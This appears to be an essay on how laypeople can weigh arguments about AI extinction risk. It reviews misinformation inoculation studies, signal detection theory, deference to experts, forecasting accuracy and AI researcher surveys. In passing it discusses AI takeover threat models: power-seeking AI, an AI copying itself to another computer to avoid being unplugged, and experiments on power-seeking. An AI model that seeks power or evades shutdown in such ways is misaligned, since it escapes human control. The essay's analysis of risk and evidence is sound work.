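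The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, and 22,632 people answered a single question about which manipulation technique a headline used. Those who had seen a video within the past day did about 5% better. The effect was just below the smallest size the researchers had said in advance would interest them. Every headline in the test used a manipulation technique, so the test couldn't show whether viewers had also started to see manipulation in headlines that weren't manipulative.

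People may not use what they learn unless someone asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), people saw the video on emotional language while scrolling through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was invented to test that technique. It made almost no difference when the feed included real tweets or invented posts that used other techniques.

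### How fast the effects fade

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month after three kinds of training. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Training | Immediately | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Text about a misleading claim that scientists disagree on global warming | 0.74 | 0.28 |
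| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | No clear effect |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. Reminders helped, especially a second video that repeated how to spot emotional language. How much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they were. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured a different outcome for each kind of training. For the game, they measured only how reliable people found misleading posts, so people who had become suspicious of every post would have done well.

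### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War, distinguishes better judgement from greater suspicion. An operator can catch more enemy planes by reading the screen better or by reporting more blips as enemy planes, but the second method also produces more false alarms.

For arguments, let *H* be the proportion of sound arguments a person accepts and *F* the proportion of unsound ones. Her discrimination, *d*′, and her response bias, *c*, are

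*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means she accepts unsound arguments as often as sound ones. A positive *c* means she is reluctant to accept arguments in general, and a negative *c* means she accepts them readily.

Suppose a reader accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Her *d*′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59, and her *c* is −0.55. After a course on misleading arguments, she accepts 60% of sound arguments and 37% of unsound ones. If the teacher tests her only on unsound arguments, the course looks like a success. But her *d*′ is 0.25 + 0.33, or about 0.58, which is almost unchanged, while her *c* has risen to 0.04. She has raised her threshold for accepting any argument without getting better at telling sound arguments from unsound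 ones.

### Which of the two does inoculation change?

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five papers on the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, using measures of discrimination and bias that don't assume normal distributions. Some of the original researchers had paid little attention to true headlines, and one paper left out people's ratings of them.

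| Change after the game or control activity (standard deviations) | Players | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reluctance to believe any headline | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The control groups had played Tetris or done nothing. The difference in reluctance is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in discrimination easily could be. The games may still improve discrimination, because the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.4 for that difference, which includes values large enough to be useful.

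Later experiments mostly supported the critics. *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports results from four teams, who found that playing the game reduced belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones. One apparent exception was an experiment in India, where 1,002 people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants, reversed the order of the sets for about half of them, and found no improvement. Their study was large enough to detect an effect of 0.45, though each test included only two true headlines.

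Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious in general. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants but reported that inoculation made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the two apart.

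In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford is cautious about the supporters' analysis because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as unrealistic examples of misinformation, adding more of them doesn't correct it. He still thinks the analysis makes it more likely that inoculation works. He also cites an independent study from 2024 in which training made people more sceptical but no better at telling misinformation from reliable information.

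A 2023 meta-analysis by Lu, Hu and colleagues also favoured inoculation, but Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. In a *Correction* (2025), Lu, Hu and colleagues clarified which studies they had included and said that leaving out one study without random assignment gave comparable results.

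The choice of test items may explain part of the disagreement. In the video experiments, the researchers wrote the bad posts to contain the technique and the matching good posts to avoid it, so anyone who learns to spot the technique will discriminate better between them. In real news, reliable sources can also show the signs that training teaches. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research finding highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers, and polarisation is one of the six signs of misinformation taught in *Bad News*. Training probably improves discrimination when the sign it teaches separates good items from bad ones, and otherwise mostly makes people warier.

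### When a higher threshold is worth having

In these terms, epistemic learned helplessness is a large rise in *c* within one field, with no change in *d*′. Alexander stopped accepting theories of the Bronze Age, including any that were sound, without getting better at judging them.

Such a shift can still reduce mistakes, depending on how many of the arguments a person hears are sound. The next table shows how often the reader from the example judges an argument correctly before and after her course, compared with someone who rejects every argument.

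| Share of arguments that are sound | Before the course | After the course | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 63% | 90% |

Someone who has taken a course in resisting bad arguments does best by rejecting every argument if only a tenth of them are sound. If nine-tenths are sound, she would have done better without the course, and better still by believing every argument, as Gwern's comment on Alexander's essay implies.

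The best threshold also depends on her discrimination and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a proportion *q* of arguments are sound, and accepting an unsound argument is *k* times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If the convincingness of sound and unsound arguments follows two normal curves with the same spread, the best threshold is

*c* = ln[*k*(1 − *q*) / *q*] / *d*′

When a tenth of the arguments are sound and both mistakes are equally bad, a reader with a *d*′ of 0.59 should set *c* at about 3.7. She would then accept fewer than one in a thousand sound arguments, so in practice she would ignore how convincing an argument is. A better judge, with a *d*′ of 2, should accept 46% of the sound arguments and 2% of the unsound ones. Alexander's policy therefore makes sense for a poor judge in a field full of bad arguments, but it would waste a good judge's abilities there.

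Seabrooke and colleagues note that people encounter more true news than false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants and found that people already told true news from false fairly well, and erred towards disbelief. So making them more suspicious would probably do more harm than good.

Nobody knows what proportion of AI risk arguments are sound, and the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If only a tenth of the warnings are sound, but rejecting a sound one is nine times as bad as accepting an unsound one, the reader with a *d*′ of 0.59 should set *c* at 0. She would then accept about 62% of the sound warnings and 38% of the unsound ones. Accepting a warning here can only mean acting on it, for example by supporting safety tests, because the harm from missing a danger is a reason to take precautions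 but doesn't make the danger more probable.

### Prebunking the AI debate

Either side of the AI debate could inoculate people against the other's arguments. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might say, "People will tell you that AI will turn evil, as it does in films. But software has no feelings, so it can't hate us." A listener who later hears Carlsmith's argument may think she already knows the answer, though his argument doesn't require AI systems to hate anyone. Someone who thinks the danger is real might say, "People will tell you that we can always unplug it. But an AI system could copy itself to another computer." A listener may later dismiss Thorstad's argument, though it is about whether AI systems would want power badly enough to take it from everyone.

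Both replies address only a weak version of the opposing view, not the best one. In McGuire's experiment, refuting some objections gave no protection against others. This is reassuring because it suggests that a better argument could still persuade a listener, provided she notices that it is a different argument.

Training against techniques has a similar problem. A warning about emotional language could make people distrust the statement that AI might kill everyone, even though any accurate warning about a lethal danger is frightening. Carlsmith's version, with its premises and probabilities, would easily pass the same check even if its premises were false. False dichotomies are better to look for because they are flaws in reasoning. "Either we stop all AI research or everyone dies" leaves out other possibilities, as does "either we build AI as fast as we can or we give up on curing cancer".

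A general warning against alarming arguments would make people less likely to accept both sound and unsound ones. They would still accept reassuring arguments as readily as before, so their beliefs would drift towards reassurance whatever the truth was. A warning about industry propaganda could push them the other way. In the first AI Impacts poll, people lowered their estimates after reading counterarguments, but the poll could not distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion as the cause.

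People are also unlikely to accept this training from a side they distrust, even if that is the side they need to hear from. Participants in *Inoculation hesitancy* thought they were better than average at detecting misinformation, and were reluctant to accept inoculation from sources they distrusted. A company's warnings about doomsayers will probably appeal most to people who already trust the company.

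### Improving discrimination

A layperson who wants to get better at telling good arguments from bad ones could try practising on examples and learning which answers were right. Seabrooke and colleagues report that this kind of practice markedly improved how well people told real images from AI-generated ones. The results for news are weaker. *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) compared this kind of practice with the game *Bad News* and with no training in 282 people, and found no detectable difference between the groups in how well they told true news from false. Practice is harder still with AI risk, because nobody can supply the right answers.

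Trying harder may help people judge arguments better. In the preprint that found inoculation made people no better at telling true news from false, paying them for correct answers did make them better, without making them more sceptical of news in general. Some errors about news therefore seem to come from a lack of effort, and a layperson worried about extinction has more reason to make that effort than someone rating headlines for a small fee. Effort will help her less where she lacks the technical knowledge to see what is wrong.

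Hearing the best opponent is more promising because the opponent can supply some of that knowledge. Suppose the reader who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones now hears a capable critic reply to every argument. If the critic talks her out of half the unsound arguments she had accepted but only a tenth of the sound ones, she ends up accepting 72% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, and her *d*′ rises from 0.59 to about 1.1. She rejects more unsound arguments than she did after the course and accepts more sound ones.

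These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on the critic being more persuasive when he is right. If he talks her out of a third of the sound arguments she had accepted and a third of the unsound ones, her *d*′ falls to about 0.34. Alexander's experience with Velikovsky was worse, because each reply persuaded him in turn. A reader can learn more from the exchange by asking each side which of its own popular arguments are bad and which of the other side's are hardest to answer.

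Checking sources is easier, and it helps readers tell sound arguments from unsound ones when the unsound ones rely more often on false or distorted evidence. Readers who looked up Velikovsky's quotations could have found that he had changed their meaning. In the AI debate, a reader can check whether a cited survey contains the figure attributed to it. But checking sources won't settle what goals future AI systems will have, since Carlsmith and Thorstad could both cite everything accurately and still disagree.

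## When is relying on proxies more accurate than judging the arguments?

Relying on a proxy is usually more accurate than judging the arguments when the people behind it get feedback on their mistakes, mostly agree, and reached their views independently. Doctors and astronomers often meet these conditions, but nobody meets all three on extinction from AI. The best proxies may still beat a layperson's own judgement on AI risk, but probably by much less than a doctor's diagnosis beats a patient's.

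### The case for deferring

The philosopher John Hardwig made a classic case for deference in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argues that someone with no evidence for a claim can still rationally believe it if she has good reasons to think that another person has good reasons to believe it. He thinks this holds even if she could not collect, judge or understand the evidence herself. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the work that supports relativity, but he thought he was rational to believe the theory.

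Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then divided up the analysis. Many authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If it were irrational to rely on reasons one can't check, the physicists' belief in their own results would be irrational too.

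Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson often shouldn't make up her own mind. She can raise an objection, but only people with the right training can judge whether it is good, and she may have to accept that it is bad even though it still seems good to her. Alexander took much the same approach to ancient history.

One objection is that someone who can't assess an expert's reasons may also be unable to tell who the experts are. Hardwig admits laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks. He suggests asking other experts, as a patient might ask her doctor about local cardiologists, and thinks even a lesser expert will know better than she does. This works for cardiologists because most doctors would recommend similar people. On AI risk, a worried researcher and a sceptical one would probably recommend different people.

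Michael Huemer's *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) compares three strategies for someone facing a public controversy. She can believe what most experts believe, which he calls credulity. She can give up on finding the answer, which he calls scepticism. Or she can practise critical thinking, which he defines as judging the arguments herself and giving no weight to the fact that an expert accepts them.

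Huemer compares these strategies to measuring instruments. If one instrument is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and you can use only one, you should use the first, even if the second is your own eyes. When experts agree, a critical thinker will either reach the same conclusion and gain nothing, or reach a different one and probably be wrong. When experts disagree, Huemer recommends scepticism, because a critical thinker probably won't be able to settle a question that experts can't. Critical thinking is therefore never the best strategy, except in special cases such as personal decisions that no expert has studied, or questions that experts are too biased to examine properly.

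He also has a good test for people who trust their own research. Suppose a student tells his professor that he has studied whether moral claims can be true and concluded that they can't. The professor would be unlikely to adopt this view on the student's word. If the student's careful study gives the professor so little reason to believe the conclusion, it is hard to see why it should give the student much more. A layperson who has spent a month reading about AI risk could ask whether she would believe a neighbour's conclusions after the same month of reading.

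The main objection to Huemer is that a layperson can use both expert opinion and her own judgment of the arguments. He replies that her judgment would add very little to the opinions of many experts, and that people are tempted to give their own impressions too much weight. The strength of both replies depends on numbers that a simple model can supply.

His argument for scepticism is also weaker than it looks. If specialists split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so trusting one at random is no better than tossing a coin. But one half may know something the other half doesn't, and a layperson who could identify the better-informed half would have a useful proxy.

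### Doing one's own research

In *Do your own research!*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) cites evidence that people who believe contrarian theories about subjects such as vaccines often do a lot of research. He thinks the research helps to mislead them, because they come across plausible falsehoods that they lack the training to recognise. Expertise is also so narrow that an expert in cognitive neuroscience may be unable to assess a claim about how children's brains develop. Levy expects laypeople who rely on themselves to do worse than a reliable authority and no better than an unreliable one.

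He still thinks laypeople should read about the evidence, but mainly to understand the experts' view rather than test it. He compares this to a school experiment on Hooke's law, the principle that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. A student whose spring seems to break the law should conclude that she has made a mistake. Similarly, a layperson who can't confirm what the experts say should mostly doubt her own inquiry, though many failures of different kinds can eventually count against the experts.

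This advice works only if there is an expert view to hold on to. A student can check her result against the textbook, but no textbook gives the probability that AI will cause human extinction. If a layperson applied Levy's method to the view of whichever specialists she read first, she would keep that view whether or not it was right. She can still use the method on narrower questions on which specialists agree, such as how engineers train a language model.

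Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) explain in *Do Your Own Research* that people become competent researchers with the help of courses, exercises, teachers and regular feedback, which they call scaffolding. Without it, beginners can become overconfident very quickly. In a 2018 experiment by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, participants diagnosed imaginary patients from symptoms that were helpful but not conclusive. They were cautious at first, but after a few diagnoses their confidence rose far above their accuracy.

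More research doesn't necessarily help laypeople judge an argument. In the nineteenth century Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. Some amateurs have since spent decades working on "solutions" and trying to persuade mathematicians that Wantzel was wrong. Ballantyne and colleagues also report that Velikovsky discouraged his followers from doing their own research and wanted them to defer to him, so deference alone would not have protected a reader who chose the wrong authority.

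This argument is harder to apply to AI risk because specialists lack some of the scaffolding too. A machine learning researcher soon finds out whether her code works, but not whether her estimate of extinction risk was any good. She still knows far more about AI systems than a layperson does, but her training gives less reason to trust her forecast of extinction than to trust her explanation of how a model works.

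### Whose opinions count

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* defends a very strong form of deference, in which people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of anyone else who is equally capable and well-informed.

In Lewis's example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have heard each other's reasons. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Adam moved back towards 80% because the leaves look so much like oak leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice, because his 80% already reflects them. When the other person knows much more, Lewis thinks one's own view adds little, like a sundial next to an atomic clock.

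Lewis asks people who dismiss experts as biased, "How are you better?" A layperson has one possible advantage in judging AI risk, since her career doesn't depend on the answer. But specialists have other advantages, such as knowing the subject, and she would need a reason to think hers matters more.

The most serious problem for Lewis is deciding whose opinions to count. He gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether there would soon be explosives vastly more powerful than any in use. Most explosives experts would have said no, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. On AI risk, a layperson could turn to the engineers who build AI systems, to safety researchers, or to people with good forecasting records.

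Some groups also attract people who already hold a particular view. Lewis notes that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion believe in God, and he would discount the second group's opinion because believers may be more likely to choose that subject. The same may be true of AI safety researchers. Lewis admits that accounting for such effects starts to look like judging the arguments directly. If a field is so divided that nobody can tell who is more reliable, he says modesty offers only "a counsel of despair", because a person who relies on her own judgment instead is unlikely to do better.

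Huemer and Lewis also face the objection that their advice undermines itself, because most of the relevant experts reject it. Huemer answers that he is writing for those experts, who must judge his argument before anyone can defer to them about it. Lewis makes an exception for beliefs about modesty itself, and concedes that this is inelegant.

### A model with two guides

Suppose that two camps disagree, and that a layperson starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right. Her own judgement picks the right camp with probability *a*, and a proxy picks it with probability *c*. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that the proxy is right are

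[*c* / (1 − *c*)] × [*a* / (1 − *a*)] if she agrees with it, and

[*c* / (1 − *c*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)] if she disagrees.

Suppose a layperson judges arguments correctly 58% of the time, roughly the figure from the experiments on one-sentence arguments, and the proxy is right 65% of the time, a figure invented for this example. When she agrees with the proxy, it is right about 72% of the time. When she disagrees, it is still right about 57% of the time, so she should side with it in both cases.

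In this model, the less accurate of two guides never changes which camp she should think is more likely to be right, but it should change how confident she is. Suppose the proxy favours the camp that thinks AI is safe. The worried camp then has about a 28% chance of being right if she also finds the reassuring arguments better, and about a 43% chance if she finds the worried camp's arguments better. If she would support an expensive precaution at 40% but not at 30%, her own judgement of the arguments should determine whether she supports it, even though the worried camp is probably wrong either way.

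The table shows how well she would do with different ways of using the two guides. A lower squared error is better.

| How she forms her view | Picks the right camp | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | (no pick) | 0.250 |
| Uses only her own judgement | 58% | 0.244 |
| Uses only the proxy | 65% | 0.228 |
| Combines them correctly | 65% | 0.222 |
| Combines them, but thinks her own judgement is right 75% of the time | 58% | 0.248 |

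Combining the guides correctly is only slightly better than using the proxy alone, as Huemer claimed. His worry about overconfidence also looks justified. A layperson who thinks she is right 75% of the time will overrule the proxy whenever she disagrees with it, and her probabilities will be hardly better than saying 50% every time.

A layperson's own judgement matters more when proxies conflict. If two independent, equally accurate proxies favour opposite camps, they cancel out, and she is left with her own judgement, which has a 58% chance of being right. But Huemer could reply that a question that divides two good proxies is probably hard, so her own accuracy on it might be closer to 50% than to 58%.

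### When the guides made the same mistake

The model fails if the same argument persuaded both the layperson and the people she uses as a proxy. In the extreme case, whatever misleads them also misleads her. Both are then wrong 35% of the time, both are right 58% of the time, and only she is wrong the remaining 7%. When they agree, they are right 58 times out of 93, or about 62%. That is slightly less than the 65% she would get from the proxy alone, and much less than the 72% she would expect if she assumed the two judgments were independent. If the true dependence is halfway between these extremes, they are right about 66% of the time when they agree.

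Someone who reads a persuasive book about the dangers of AI could easily feel reassured that she has judged it well because several specialists accept the same argument. A reader convinced by a sceptical book can be wrongly reassured in the same way. *Playing the expert doing your own research as epistemic cosplay* (2023) argues that people who think they are doing their own research often just repeat the arguments of experts they have chosen by lay judgement. If so, their own view adds nothing to those experts' views.

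The members of a proxy can also share their mistakes. Lewis points out that averaging many people's estimates usually reduces the error, as when people guess the number of sweets in a jar. If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of *n* people has a standard deviation of

σ√[ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*].

If 100 people make independent errors, the average of their estimates has a tenth of one person's typical error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has 71% of one person's typical error, and adding another million people would make almost no difference. A hundred specialists who all rely on the same argument may therefore be little more accurate than a few.

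Deference can create this problem. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and a third equally good judge, Charlie, would say 40% on his own. If Charlie averages his figure with what the other two now say, he gets 60%. The average of their three original views is 53%. Charlie's result is higher because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reports a similar result from unpublished simulations of people guessing a cow's weight in turn. The more each person defers to the average so far, the more slowly the group approaches the true weight.

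### How accurate were the tournament's forecasters?

The best available test of the proxies people use for AI risk is a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

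Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A typical member of the public would have ranked about 97th out of 100 participants. Some of this gap may reflect effort, since the participants had months to discuss their forecasts. The gap is still good evidence that a layperson should prefer either group's forecasts on such questions to her own first guess.

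She might have done as well as a typical participant without consulting anyone, though. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat extending the trend.

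Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
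| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models probably explains most of each outcome, so the real ratio could be closer to that of a single outcome, which is between 2 and 4 to 1.

The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change in both fields, which made them less accurate than specialists on AI but more accurate on hydrogen. The two groups' similar overall scores may therefore depend on which questions the organisers chose,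 and don't show that the groups are equally good at forecasting AI.

These scores don't help a layperson choose between the two groups on extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. The test was fairly weak, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill and only some of them were about AI. A connection could still appear when more questions have answers in 2030.

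### How AI risk compares with easier cases

Feedback makes a proxy more reliable because people can learn from their mistakes and outsiders can see who learns. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked short-term forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters expected much less progress than occurred. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This is a reason to trust the researchers more than the superforecasters about next year's benchmark results.

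A good forecasting record is a much weaker reason to trust someone's forecasts about extinction, since nobody can score those forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that skill at forecasting in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, asks why anyone should expect them to foresee AI progress, and answers that long-run progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular. That regularity may help people predict what AI systems will be able to do, but there is no similarly regular record of AI catastrophes to base predictions on.

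Agreement among experts is useful because it spares a layperson from choosing between them, and because many separate experts are unlikely to make the same mistake. But specialists disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. Hardwig, like Huemer, says that a layperson in this situation should suspend belief if she can, because her own casual inquiry can't settle what the experts' long study has not. She can still use the range of specialist opinion as a weaker proxy. It gives her a reason to doubt anyone who is certain, though it doesn't tell her which estimate is best.

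The views within each camp are also probably not independent. Many people worried about AI have read the same few writers and know one another, and superforecasters may share a habit of expecting slow change. This is a reason to give each camp less weight than its size suggests, though it doesn't show that either is wrong. The most informative specialists are probably those who reached their view in a different way from their colleagues, or changed their minds against their own interests.

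### What a layperson can judge for herself

Lewis suggests a compromise in which a layperson works out for herself how the questions in an argument fit together but relies on specialists for the probabilities. He gives the example of astronomers who thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with early rocket scientists about the acceleration it would need, but whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it was a question for the rocket scientists. Someone who had mapped out the argument could have seen which group to ask.

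She can do the same with Carlsmith's premises:

- **Whether people can and will build very capable AI systems.** She should mostly defer on what will be possible, because forecasters have some record to go on and even the two opposed groups in the 2023 study largely agreed about this century. She can judge the incentives to build such systems fairly well from what companies and governments spend.
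- **Whether it is hard to stop such systems seeking power, and whether some will do so.** Her own judgement is weakest here. She can check whether an experiment included an instruction such as "at all costs", but she can't easily tell how a different method of training would change the result.
- **Whether people would correct the problem in time.** AI researchers have no special training in how governments and the public respond to danger. She can compare their predictions with past emergencies and with what historians and political scientists think.
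- **Whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe.** This is largely a question of values, so she can reasonably rely on her own judgement after hearing the arguments.

She can also check how someone has combined the premises' probabilities, which needs patience more than technical knowledge.

The probabilities a layperson takes from others limit how much her own judgement can change the final estimate. If she accepts Carlsmith's figures of 52%, 40% and 65% for the first three premises, their product is about 14%, so her views on the last two can put her estimate anywhere from 0% to 14%. If she instead defers to a specialist who gives the second premise 10%, the maximum falls to about 3%. Her choice of specialist on the second premise, the technical question she is least able to judge, can therefore affect her estimate as much as her own judgement of the last two.

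## What should someone believe about AI risk after declining to judge the arguments?

Someone who declines to judge the arguments should probably hold a range of probabilities, and roughly 1% to 10% is easier to defend than any single number. Alexander advises sticking with one's prior but gives no figure. He could take his view of the Bronze Age from the professors, but the obvious sources for a view on AI risk give probabilities that differ more than a hundredfold.

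### One's own community

Most people begin with what the people around them think. According to Alexander, the average uneducated person resists clever arguments by never accepting a belief that sounds "weird". This can work well. A law student who commented on the essay at Slate Star Codex had found the old arguments for compulsory sterilisation very convincing while researching the history of eugenics. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law. Pierce Butler, a Catholic whom the student considered wrong about everything else, was the only justice to dissent. Butler gave no reasons, so he may have been right by luck. But if his religion made the idea sound weird to him, it protected him from an argument that had persuaded some of the best lawyers in the country.

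But what sounds weird depends on one's circle. Alexander says that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work. His policy can lead people in different circles to opposite beliefs about AI. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed had a median of about 50% before the talk. The sceptics in the 2023 study ended at 0.12%.

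Suppose Anna works with AI safety researchers and Ben works with forecasters who agree with the sceptics. Both refuse to let arguments move them. Anna keeps her estimate of the risk at 25% because her friends would find it weird to call the danger negligible, and Ben keeps his at 0.1% because his friends would laugh at 25%. They have followed the same policy equally faithfully, and at least one of them is badly wrong. Each could ask whether they would believe something else after taking a different job in a different city. If so, their community's view deserves little weight.

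### Slow change and failed prophecies

A person could instead assume, as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study did, that the world usually changes slowly. A crude calculation gives a lower risk than the sceptics' estimate. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, and a constant extinction risk of around one in 300,000 per year would add up to about 0.025% over the next 75 years.

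But nobody had machines more capable than people during those 300,000 years, so using that period to estimate the risk from AI is a bit like judging a new drug by the health of people who never took it. Superforecasters, the people best known for expecting slow change, have also begun to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that answers the same questions repeatedly. In the first wave, superforecasters most often expected AI to be the "technology of the decade". By the eighth, their most common answer was "technology of the century". A technology can be that important without killing anyone, but the forecasters who relied on the assumption of slow change now support it less.

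The record of failed predictions of doom, which Briggs used, also points to a low figure. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a number. After *n* failures in a row, the next prediction has a 1 / (*n* + 2) chance of being right. That chance is about 0.5% if the AI warning belongs with 200 failed prophecies, and about 8% if it belongs with ten false alarms that scientists raised about their own technology. The answer therefore depends mostly on which past warnings she counts, and she can't choose them without looking at what the AI warning is based on.

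The record of failed extinction predictions is also incomplete as evidence, because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to count it. Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, and some famous ones failed too, such as Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The overall record is a good reason to start with a low probability of AI catastrophe, but not zero.

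### AI researchers

The most quoted figure comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which 2,778 people answered, 15% of those contacted. Each person randomly received one of three questions about the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2% for the question about future AI advances in general. The median rose to 10% for the question about people's inability to control advanced AI systems.

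Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. A higher second answer resembles the conjunction fallacy, the mistake forecasters made about Poland. The groups' answers differ less than their medians do, since 47% of the first group gave a figure of about 10% or more, compared with 51% of the second. People like round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

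The choice between median and mean matters more. A layperson who thinks each researcher is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, because her own probability is then the average of theirs. But the mean depends heavily on extreme answers. If 90 researchers say 5% and ten say 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. She may doubt that the ten thought hard about their figure. The median ignores how high that figure is, which helps if the ten were careless but loses information if they knew something the others didn't.

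Researchers know the technology, and the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the objection that worried people were more likely to respond by pointing out that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But the second point raises another objection, because it means people say 5% when they have barely considered the question. On a related question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though between the last two surveys researchers began forecasting human-level AI at least 13 years sooner. The figure may be a stable judgement, or it may just be how people express "unlikely but possible".

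Critics also object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that the wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that simply asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes that existential threats were not their main concern. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which they see every day.

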